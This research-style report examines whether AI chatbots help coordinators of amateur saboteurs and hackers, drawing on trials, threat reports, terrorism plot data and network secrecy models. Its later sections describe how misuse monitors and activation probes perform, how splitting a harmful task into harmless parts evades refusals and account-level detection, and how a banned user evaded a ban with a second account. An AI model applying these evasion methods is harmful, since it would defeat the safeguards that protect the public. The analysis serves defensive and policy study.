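The experts who write test questions use the right terms and include only the details that matter. A beginner whose experiment fails has to notice the failure, describe it, and judge whether the AI's answer makes sense. Real results are also messier than test material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, says that existing benchmarks use images and charts selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

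Arithmetic also explains some of the disagreement. A test question usually needs one right answer, while a laboratory project needs every step to work. In a five-step project, guidance that raises the chance of success at each step from 60% to 70% roughly doubles the chance of finishing, from 8% to 17%. But most people would still fail, and a trial with about 75 people in each group could easily miss the improvement.

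It is less clear who gains most. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Among novice hackers, however, Che and colleagues found that the weakest gained most. This may be because hackers who already have working code mostly need help getting started, while someone whose cell cultures are dying needs to know which of several suggestions to believe. If the review is right, the people to worry about in biology are those with some relevant training, who are far fewer than the general public.

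### Low-skilled attackers in practice

Trials measure what volunteers do with an assigned task, whereas providers can see what real attackers ask for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may account for part of the increase.

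Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between users' skill and the rest of their risk score. On average, the least skilled users employed about 16 different attack techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The riskiest accounts stood out because their users employed AI inside a network after breaking in, instead of only to prepare the attack.

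Talos, Cisco's security research arm, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026. Its researchers collected logs of AI use that attackers had left on computers, and judged that the attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. One person with little understanding of programming got a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic, and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. But this user met more objections from the model as the target became obvious, and had to keep arguing with it to get bugs fixed. Another attacker used a model to try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without getting in.

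The skilled users did much better. One group divided its attacks among more than a dozen specialized AI agents and broke into organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia, with no human action during the attack. Another user, who understood the bulk email business but not software, fell between these extremes. AI built that person an elaborate mailing system, but much of its work after that was repairing problems caused by its own earlier changes.

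Guru and colleagues counted what people tried to do with the model and scored how worrying it was, without predicting whether an attack would succeed. Talos looked at what people had built and how well it worked. These findings can differ because a beginner can ask for 16 techniques and get working versions of only a few. Both samples also overrepresent careless attackers, since Guru and colleagues studied only people whom Anthropic caught and Talos studied only people who left logs behind.

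Public field evidence about novices in biology is much more limited. All five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involve working scientists, and the company does not say that any of them intended harm.

### Groups of workers who use AI every day

The closest existing cases are criminal and state-run workforces. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held in compounds and forced to run online scams. Supervisors give them scripts, false identities and targets. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for a romance scam, apparently run from a new compound in Cambodia. AI suits this work because many workers do not speak the victims' language. But compounds control their workers with guards and locked doors, which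 a coordinator cannot do with recruits scattered across several countries.

North Korea's remote workers are a clearer example of AI replacing skill. The government earns money by placing thousands of them in technology jobs abroad under false identities. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some who held jobs at large American companies seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without its Claude models. Earlier workers had needed years of specialized training. However, office programming suits AI especially well because the work is digital, the employer explains what it wants, and colleagues point out mistakes.

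A network of dating apps came even closer to the threat model. According to Anthropic, a studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio mixed in gig workers, about one for every three AI characters. The workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which the AI could not do. Their activity persuaded customers that the other profiles were real too.

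The workers needed almost no skill, because a second AI model suggested three replies for each conversation and the worker tapped one. The studio paid them by the message, call or follow. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. If a person could write 500 a day, the studio would have needed roughly 340 people working every day to send as many. AI let the studio keep human workers for the few jobs that needed a face. It did not make a new kind of harm possible, since dating scams with paid writers existed long before this.

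AI can also help manage people. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who ran propaganda through a local radio station. The operator had Claude write employment contracts that required political loyalty, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to keep or fire. In other influence campaigns, organizers put their doctrine, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection into shared files that the AI read. The people producing the content did not need to coordinate with or even know about one another. A sabotage coordinator could use shared files in the same way to give every recruit consistent guidance, though none of these cases involved physical attacks.

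### Whether a coordinator needs recruits at all

If AI can do most of the work, recruits may be a needless risk, because they talk, demand money and make mistakes. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The attackers set up Claude to find weaknesses, break into networks and steal data, with human input needed at only a few key moments. Anthropic estimated at the time that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Guru and colleagues gave the group the highest possible risk score, although it used no more techniques than many medium-risk users. Its advantage came from connecting AI agents to attack tools so that the agents could carry out one stage of an attack after another.

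A state backed that campaign, but some of the 2026 cases had no state behind them. The hacktivist with the stolen access keys worked alone, targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. The same person built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. For work like this, adding software agents costs less than adding people and avoids the risk that a recruit will talk about the operation.

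People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Those are the coordinator's jobs, so a coordinator who does them and gives the rest of the work to agents doesn't need a hundred unskilled hackers.

AI agents cannot carry petrol to a warehouse or hold a passport. North Korea's remote-worker scheme likewise depends on people to do what its workers cannot do from abroad. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept company laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. American prosecutors said the scheme placed workers at 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Her role required an American address and someone there to receive the laptops, but she did not need to know how to program.

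Chapman's prison sentence suggests that recruits are also useful for taking on legal risk. Police could arrest her, but the workers and their managers were out of reach. Police could also arrest Dylan Earl, but not the people who hired him through Wagner accounts. An AI agent cannot fill this role because it cannot go to prison. This protection matters less to a hacker who already lives in a country that will not extradite them.

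Real identities are a weaker reason to recruit people, because criminals can steal them. The North Korean workers used the identities of real Americans without their consent. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked the AI companies also used bots to open accounts and pass automated identity checks. In a separate scheme, a fake website sent victims through a genuine identity check and then took over the verified session. Criminals may still need a willing account owner if the bank calls with questions or the money has to be withdrawn as cash.

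The need for recruits therefore depends on the harm. It is greatest for arson, sabotage, reconnaissance on foot and moving weapons or cash. Fraud needs some people, mainly to collect money and appear on camera, though better video fakes could reduce that number. Propaganda can run on invented people, but Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no genuine response, so real supporters with real friends may still be useful. Recruits add little to data theft or network break-ins unless someone has to enter a building or plug in a device. Laboratory work still usually needs people, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that AI systems have already planned and carried out some physical experiments on their own.

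Better agents could also change what the remaining recruits do. If a coordinator gives all the difficult work to software, recruits are left with jobs such as receiving a parcel, taking a photograph or keeping a laptop plugged in. Those jobs need so little guidance that a recruit may never ask a chatbot anything.

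## Why large groups of amateurs fail or are caught

Every recruit is another person who might confess, boast, make a mistake that police notice, or turn out to be an informant. Suppose each independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plan. The chance that at least one of N recruits does so is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 23% for five recruits, 54% for fifteen and over 99% for a hundred.

This makes backups less attractive. In the earlier example, a job has five parts, and an amateur completes each one 60% of the time. Putting three recruits on each part instead of one raises the chance of completing all five from 8% to 72%, but it also more than doubles the chance of exposure. If any exposure stops the plan, the coordinator needs every part to work and everyone to keep the secret.

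| Recruits per part | People | All parts work | Someone exposes the plan | All parts work and nobody exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 10 | 42% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 15 | 72% | 54% | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 88% | 64% | 31% |
| 5 | 25 | 95% | 72% | 26% |

Adding a fourth recruit to each part lowers the plan's chance of success. If each recruit had a 20% chance of exposing the plan, two per part would be best, and the plan would still succeed less than 5% of the time.

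The 5% figure is only an illustration, and real recruits' risks are not independent. One arrest can lead police to the arrested person's friends, and a channel that police are monitoring can expose everyone at once. If the only danger is a 5% chance that police are reading the coordinator's messages, the risk is 5% whether there are five recruits or a hundred, but a coordinator with a hundred would lose all of them together.

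The calculation also leaves out the people who refuse. If one person in ten agrees to take part, a coordinator who wants fifteen recruits has to approach 150 people. Even if each of the 135 who refuse has only a 1% chance of going to the police, the total chance of exposure rises from 54% to 88%. Privet Bot's recruiter, for example, explained his offers to undercover journalists.

Exposure costs a coordinator less when many small harms add up, because one arrest does not stop the other recruits.

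### How long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the risk of a leak from real scandals. Grimes, a physicist by training, wanted to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret. In his model, each of N conspirators has a probability p of leaking in any year. The expected rate of leaks is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

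L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

He estimated p from three cases: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program (up to 30,000 people, six years), the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis (6,700 people, 25 years), and misleading forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years). The lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year, and the highest, from the FBI case, was about 60 times that. At the lowest rate, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years with at most about 2,500 members, or for ten years with at most about 1,250.

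Because of a mathematical error, the original paper's graphs showed the chance that the secret had come out rising and then falling for groups whose members gradually die. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that a conspiracy cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the total of φ over time, which allows for a changing number of conspirators. This did not change the results for groups of constant size.

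The data are a bigger problem. Robbins points out that Grimes counted the agency's whole workforce, including janitors, and included no conspiracies of ten or twenty people. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that a sample of exposed conspiracies cannot show how many others stayed hidden. Counting people who knew nothing makes conspirators look more discreet than they were, while leaving out conspiracies that stayed hidden has the opposite effect.

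Grimes's leak rates are almost certainly too low for amateur criminals. Even at his highest rate, from the FBI case, a hundred recruits would have a 98% chance of going a year without a leak. His model leaves out discovery by outsiders, including police, and his cases involved institutions whose employees had careers to protect.

Hagen also argues that a plan can succeed even if it is later exposed, since many plans need only temporary secrecy. In the London warehouse fire, the men under Dylan Earl heard about the job and carried it out on the same day, and they were arrested only after the fire. A coordinator whom police cannot reach may accept such arrests. A short campaign also gives volunteers less time to lose interest, as many in Ukraine's IT Army did.

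### One hub or many connections

How much police learn from one arrest depends on whom the arrested person knows. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) uses game theory to find the network structure that best balances secrecy against communication.

*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) gives formulas for scoring a group's communication and secrecy. For a group of n people, the communication score is n(n − 1) divided by the sum of the distances between all pairs, counted in both directions. It equals 1 if every member talks directly to every other. The secrecy score is the average share of the group that stays hidden after police find one member. If that member has d contacts, and police trace each contact with probability p, the share is (n − 1 − pd)/n. The best structure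 has the highest product of the two scores.

In a group of one coordinator and ten recruits who know only the coordinator, recruits have to message each other through the coordinator, so the communication score is 0.55. If police can trace every contact, finding a recruit exposes that recruit and the coordinator, and nine of the eleven people stay hidden. Finding the coordinator exposes everyone. If police are equally likely to find any of the eleven first, the secrecy score is 0.74, and the product of the two scores is 0.41. If all eleven knew each other, finding anyone would expose the whole group, so the secrecy score and the product would both be zero.

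When police can rarely trace contacts, the fully connected group does better because it communicates more easily. Under these formulas, the hub does better whenever p is above one half, whatever the size of the group. The formulas probably understate the hub's appeal to a coordinator of amateurs, because they count contact between recruits as a benefit, and recruits with separate small tasks may have no reason to talk to each other.

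However, the person with the most contacts is also the easiest to notice. Lindelauf and colleagues considered a version in which the chance of being found grows with the number of contacts. In the eleven-person example, this raises the chance that police find the coordinator first from 9% to 35% and lowers the secrecy score from 0.74 to 0.53. The best structures are then small connected cells, or rings and wheels in which members have a few contacts each.

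The model also covers only one step of an investigation. Police who trace a recruit to the coordinator can search the coordinator's phone and find the other recruits. A hub therefore protects recruits from each other's mistakes only if police cannot use the coordinator's account to find the coordinator or their records. That may be true of an intelligence officer in Moscow, but is less likely for an organizer in the same city as the recruits.

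Real groups may not plan this carefully. The review describes research on the cells behind attacks in Madrid and Southeast Asia. These cells became more tightly connected as the attacks approached and showed little sign of reorganizing for secrecy. Earl's group also grew through personal contacts. But outsiders' maps of such groups are uncertain. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) warns that they partly reflect how observers collected and interpreted the evidence.

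### Control leaves evidence

A coordinator has to give recruits instructions, check their work and pay them, and this contact makes it harder to stay hidden. *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro's 2013 book on how terrorist groups manage their members, examines how the tools leaders use to enforce discipline create weaknesses that governments can exploit.

Boing Boing (2013) summarizes an essay in which Shapiro argues that people willing to join such groups tend to be undisciplined, so leaders have to watch them closely. Successful leaders, from the IRA to al-Qaeda, kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending. Capturing a leader could then bring down the organization. But without close oversight, the group risked chaotic attacks that worked against each other.

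Recruiters who hire strangers online have the same problem. The videos they demand as proof are also evidence of the crime, and the identity documents they collect could become a list of suspects if police seized them. Payments from a shared wallet also leave a trail. A recruiter could drop these controls, but recruits could then easily take the money and do nothing.

### Whether larger plots fail more often

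Published data on terrorist plots do not show that adding people generally makes failure more likely. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), from the START research consortium at the University of Maryland, found that plots with more people succeeded more often among 475 American plots between 1980 and 2015. Plots by one person at least partly succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for two or three people and 73.2% for four or more. In England and Wales, Nottingham Trent University's *Analysis of lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024) reports that 30% of lone attackers completed their plan, compared with 40% of pairs and 41% of people in groups.

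START suggests that several people can divide the preparations, so that each does fewer suspicious things, but calls this explanation "largely conjecture". The kind of crime may also explain some of the difference. Environmental extremists, who often attack property, were responsible for more than a hundred of the plots in its dataset. Property crimes tend to succeed more often than attacks on people, and START did not adjust for this.

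Plots that involved less preparation generally succeeded more often. Those with no more than two known preparatory acts succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 23.5% for those with more than ten. Plots prepared in three weeks or less succeeded 83.3% of the time. Longer plots did worse, but the rate did not fall steadily with length. It was 37.5% for plots lasting three to four months and nearly 60% for those lasting longer. By these figures, a coordinator who gives each recruit one quick task has an advantage, as long as the whole job does not need many steps.

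In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) studied extremist crimes from 1990 to 2021 by people who had radicalized in the United States. They counted an attack as carried out if the plotters used their weapon, even if it did little damage. By that standard, 76.5% of property crimes were carried out, compared with 27.9% of plots to kill or injure at least four people. Only 9.1% of all such plots caused that many casualties. The arson and vandalism that Russian recruiters pay for are closer to the property crimes, which were usually carried out.

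For violent plots, Jensen and colleagues also estimated each factor's effect on success while holding the others constant. Acting alone made no statistically significant difference. Each additional connection in a plotter's social network raised the odds of success by 26%, but trying to recruit people for the plot lowered them by 82%. If a plot otherwise had an even chance of success, trying to recruit would reduce that chance to about 15%.

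Trusted friends may help a plot, while searching for new people may endanger it. That would be bad for a coordinator who depends on strangers. But police learn more about plots they infiltrate, so recruitment attempts may just be easier to document in plots that failed.

These studies provide little evidence about groups of fifty or a hundred people. START's largest size category is four or more people, and START (2017) found that two-thirds of jihadist plots against the American homeland involved only one person. The rise in success rates may reflect the advantages of a small team, and it may stop or reverse as groups grow larger.

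### Who gives the warning

In the mass-casualty plots that police foiled, Jensen and colleagues found that members of the public gave the first warning in 33% of cases, informants or undercover agents in about 25%, and family or friends in nearly 10%. Another 14% came to light through separate investigations. People within the group gave the first warning in only 4%, partly because many of these plotters had no group.

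The 5% chance of exposure in the opening example should therefore account for the people around each recruit as well as the recruit's own discretion. A recruit who believes a harmless cover story sees no need for secrecy and may describe the job to relatives, flatmates and neighbours. Most of them would suspect nothing either, but with a hundred recruits, a strange request to deliver a package or photograph a railway might worry someone.

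Once police know about a plot, it rarely succeeds. An informant lowered the odds of success by 93% and a tip from a bystander by 92%. Either would reduce an even chance to about 7%. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) reached a similar conclusion from 176 failed or thwarted plots against American targets. Most failed because ordinary police work and domestic intelligence revealed what the plotters were doing, not because an analyst pieced together scattered clues. This evidence comes mostly from plots in which at least one person knew the purpose, so an informant or a relative had something to report. If every recruit has been told a cover story, police may have only scattered clues.

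### Russia's move toward professionals

Western officials say that the recent sabotage campaign has followed this pattern. The Moscow Times, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that hiring amateurs gave Russia more capacity at lower cost but reduced competence and secrecy, and that European authorities had stopped more plots than recruits had carried out. That comparison is hard to check because governments know about plots they have never made public, and some successful arsons probably still look like accidents or ordinary crime.

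In May 2026 Poland's Internal Security Agency, the ABW, said that Russian services still relied mainly on one-time agents recruited online in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*. But in 2024 and 2025 the services put more effort into "complex sabotage cells" that drew on organized crime. They preferred former soldiers, police officers and Wagner mercenaries, and increased training inside Russia. Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as in the previous 33 years, and arrested 62 people.

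This is some of the best evidence that a well-funded coordinator found amateurs inadequate, but it may also mean that the coordinator's aims changed. The ABW says Russia now accepts that its operations may kill people, and attacks on railways need more skill than vandalism. The agency also described only the cases it knew about, and investigators may pay more attention to a trained cell than to a teenager spraying graffiti.

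Ordinary citizens still make up most of the perpetrators in ICCT's dataset, so the Polish findings don't mean that Russia has stopped using amateurs. The categories may overlap, though, because a criminal hired by a gang could count as an ordinary citizen in that dataset and also belong to one of the cells the ABW describes. Russia may use professionals for difficult jobs and still pay strangers to do simple ones.

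### When a failed attack still helps the coordinator

A failed plot can still be useful to the person who ordered it. Kinga Redlowska says in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed or low-impact attacks spread fear, use up security resources and test how governments respond. The head of a large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that investigating Russian interference took as much of the agency's time as terrorism, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Officials said the campaign cost Russia almost nothing, but investigating it required several countries to work together.

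The argument that failed plots use up police time is stronger than the argument that they spread fear. An investigation takes work even if nothing burned, and a coordinator can offer a stranger a few hundred dollars much faster than detectives can trace the offer across several borders. But a plot frightens people outside the investigation only if it leads to an attack, an announcement or a public trial.

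Failure also hurts the coordinator. Arrests can reveal recruiters, wallets and methods, and may deter others from accepting such jobs. The claim that Russia benefits from every outcome is difficult to test without specifying what would count as a loss for Moscow. The ABW's report suggests that Russia wanted more than nuisance, since it would otherwise have had little reason to pay for training.

A state that wants to distract and unsettle a rival can benefit from a hundred clumsy attempts. Someone who wants to destroy a particular installation or make a weapon gains much less from them, and the first failure may lead to better security at the target.

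### Which weaknesses AI could reduce

AI guidance could prevent some mistakes. In Jensen and colleagues' data, which combine property crimes and violent plots, 42.8% of plots went ahead, police foiled about half, and just over 8% failed because of errors, broken weapons or a change of target. Even if guidance had prevented all of those failures, the share that went ahead would have risen only to about 51%. The increase could be larger if better instructions also prevented the mistakes that attracted police.

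A larger benefit may be that the coordinator needs fewer people. If guidance raised each recruit's chance of completing a part from 60% to 90%, ten recruits, two per part, would have a 57% chance of completing all five parts without anyone exposing the plan. With fifteen unaided amateurs, the coordinator could get only a 33% chance. But this assumes far more help than the trials of laboratory novices found.

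AI could also reduce the number of messages between people. A recruit who asks a chatbot how to fix a problem does not have to ask a friend, who might report them, or the coordinator, whose account police might be watching. AI would help less against informants. A model that interviews recruits through messages has no obvious way to tell a willing criminal from an undercover police officer, and the Islamic State's planners themselves mistook one for the other. If the model also lets a coordinator approach more strangers, the number of people who can report the approach rises in proportion.

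Finally, conversations with AI can become evidence, as Jaswant Singh Chail's messages to his chatbot did. A coordinator who uses a model to assign tasks, check videos and track payments creates the kind of detailed record that Shapiro describes, with dates and the coordinator's own explanations. If the model is a commercial chatbot, the provider may have a copy of this record before the police know about the plot. Running an open-weight model on a private computer keeps the record from a provider, but police can still find it if they seize the computer and the coordinator has not erased it.

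## What safeguards that judge one user at a time can detect

Suppose a recruit who has agreed to burn down a warehouse asks a chatbot how to do it without leaving evidence. The first safeguard is the model's training, which should lead it to refuse based on the request and the earlier messages in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to allow neutral questions about violence for purposes such as history or prevention.

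If the model answers anyway, a filter may block the reply. The filter uses the same conversation but only has to classify it, so a trick that gets the model to help may not work on the filter. OpenAI also runs automated systems that flag suspicious conversations for trained reviewers. The reviewers have more evidence because they can read the surrounding conversation and check the account's past activity. They might learn, for example, that the recruit asked about the warehouse's guards a week earlier.

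Reviewers can dismiss the case, pass it to investigators or ban the user. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and the company tries to stop the user from opening new ones. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company tells the police.

If a recruit asks which night bus goes to the industrial estate, the model answers, the filter doesn't block anything, and no reviewer opens the account.

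### Monitors that work in real time

Filters have become cheaper and more accurate, partly because some now examine a language model's internal values instead of text. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes internal values, called activations, for each one. A probe is a small classifier that analyzes these activations while the model runs, so the provider does not have to pay to run a second model on all the text.

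*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that Reflection built for its Beam model and announced in November. The probe covers only hacking. The researchers split long conversations between users and AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk harmful or harmless. They trained the probe on more than a million chunks and tested it on new conversations.

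The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text instead, caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample, and the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in the final test. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6%.

Wrongly interrupting one conversation in twenty would annoy many customers, but the harmless conversations in this test were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the same setting flagged 0.56%, which would still mean 5,600 false alarms per million. Language models that read whole sessions flagged fewer than one in a thousand.

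The probe's main result comes from long conversations, but a recruit with a small task may send only one message. On a set of single requests, the probe flagged 78.7% of the harmful ones and 5.73% of the harmless ones.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, at least one attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors they tested, and the attacker had had no chance to practise against the probe.

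In one synthetic conversation, a user asked an agent to permanently destroy a company's billing records, calling it routine clean-up. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's response, but Kimi K3 flagged neither. A cover story may therefore fail to hide a task that is harmful in itself, even if the recruit believes the story.

### Why harmless parts get through

The question about the night bus is different because the conversation contains no evidence of harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask about that bus in a month and one of them is the recruit. If they all use similar words, a filter that blocks the recruit also blocks the other 999. A more accurate classifier would not help, since the evidence is in the recruit's messages with the coordinator.

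Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this argument experimentally in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They credit an earlier version of it to David Glukhov and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that no system of refusals can guarantee safety because some malicious tasks are combinations of harmless ones.

An attacker can give the hard but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that refuses very little. One test of this method used 300 programming tasks whose goal was working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote ordinary secure code, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, added the hole. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact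 percentages are less reliable than they would be if experts had reviewed the code.

The strong model in this experiment never did anything wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could enable harm in this way, so better refusal training would not solve the problem.

A human recruit can replace the weak model. Lighting a fire is harmful but easy, and a willing recruit needs a chatbot only for things like directions, a translation or help with a phone. The coordinator doesn't have to split up the job cleverly, because the harmful part never involves the AI.

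### Splitting a question within one account

Many harmful tasks are harder to split than this. A person who wants dangerous technical knowledge has to ask about the subject, and some of the parts may look suspicious. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such splitting works and how well a provider can detect it. Its motivating case is the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he never asked how to build a bomb.

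The benchmark needed questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept a question only if several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, a more cautious model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Fifty biology questions and some hacking questions met these criteria. No human expert confirmed the answers.

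A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the attacker. It split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. By splitting them up, the attacker got 45.3% right, and 50.6% after the researchers trained it, using only harmless questions, to split questions better.

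The rise from 1.3% to about 50% overstates the gain. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused to answer. If each multiple-choice question had four options, random guessing would score 25%, roughly what the small model scored on its own. By that comparison, GPT-5's help added about 25 percentage points. The gain on the hacking questions was smaller.

Refusal training still stopped many of the parts. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. But the attacker could send up to twelve parts per question and needed only enough replies to work out the answer. Splitting had the biggest advantage over known jailbreaks against GPT-5, the most cautious model, where those jailbreaks scored at most 18.7%. The best jailbreak did about as well as splitting against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused less often.

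These models were from 2025. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert person. Active Site's laboratory trial is a reason to stress "imperfect". The beginners in that trial had much more help than this and no refusals to get around.

### What a memory of each account adds

The same researchers then tested whether a provider could detect the splitting. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

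Llama Guard, a widely used filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreak attempts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Extra training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless items in this test were also parts of biology questions, so the filter had to make finer distinctions than it would in ordinary traffic, where most questions aren't about biology.

The next step was to judge the whole account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from the account's entire history and had a classifier read them together. A classifier that reads only the most recent messages would miss the suspicious ones if the user sent enough ordinary messages after them. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, AUC rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for accounts. With the smaller trained filter, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

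Memory therefore helps, especially if the model reading it is good at connecting the messages, but it is still far from reliable enough to justify banning people. An AUC of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen harmless account looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmful one about one time in seven, and a provider has far more harmless accounts. Mixing in harmless messages still raised the false-positive rate, even with the improved memory.

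All of this depends on the provider being able to link everything a person asks to one stable account. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts, and suggest that identity or payment checks could make this expensive. Such checks would do little to stop a coordinator's recruits, who are real people with their own accounts. If twelve recruits each ask one part of a question, the memory for each account contains one clue instead of the twelve it would contain if one person had asked every part. The test accounts had at least ten earlier messages, so the results don't show how well the safeguard works on accounts with only one.

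### Knowing when harm begins

A monitor that recognizes a harmful conversation also has to act at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this using 582 conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests to an AI agent, and 583 harmless ones for comparison.

Most of the monitors did well by the usual measures. The best had an AUC of 0.96. When set to flag no more than 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones.

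Pramod and colleagues then asked whether the first warning came during a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent agrees at message 25 to send an email designed to steal passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A warning at message 1 would be too early, since nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft.

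Monitors that judged the agent's actions gave their first warning inside the window in only 33 to 50% of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the other warnings came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. Counting warnings up to four messages before the window raised the share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors checked this way.

An early warning comes before the provider knows whether the conversation will turn out to be harmful. A user who stops after the preparations, or whom the model would have refused anyway, is treated the same as one whose conversation does become harmful. Most monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Flagging these conversations makes sense for a reviewer looking for people with bad intentions, but less sense for a system that automatically cuts conversations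 off.

A monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, while Llama Guard got 0.60 on split biology questions. The likely reason for the gap is that the Oxford agents carried out the tasks themselves, and an email that steals passwords looks bad on its own, whereas the biology models only supplied information. Splitting a task therefore probably hides much less when the AI does the work than when it answers questions for people who will do the work, such as recruits carrying out a physical task.

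The Oxford figures come from artificial conversations in which one open-weight model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools. Language models marked where the harm began. A second model checked 40 of the conversations and chose exactly the same message about two-thirds of the time.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known test of a ban and of the rules for telling the police is a case from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. It involved one person and no coordinator, but it shows what can happen after automated systems flag a user.

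In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but did not tell the police. Authorities say that in February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

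Later that month, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rules required for a referral to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar had opened a second account that OpenAI's system for recognizing returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public.

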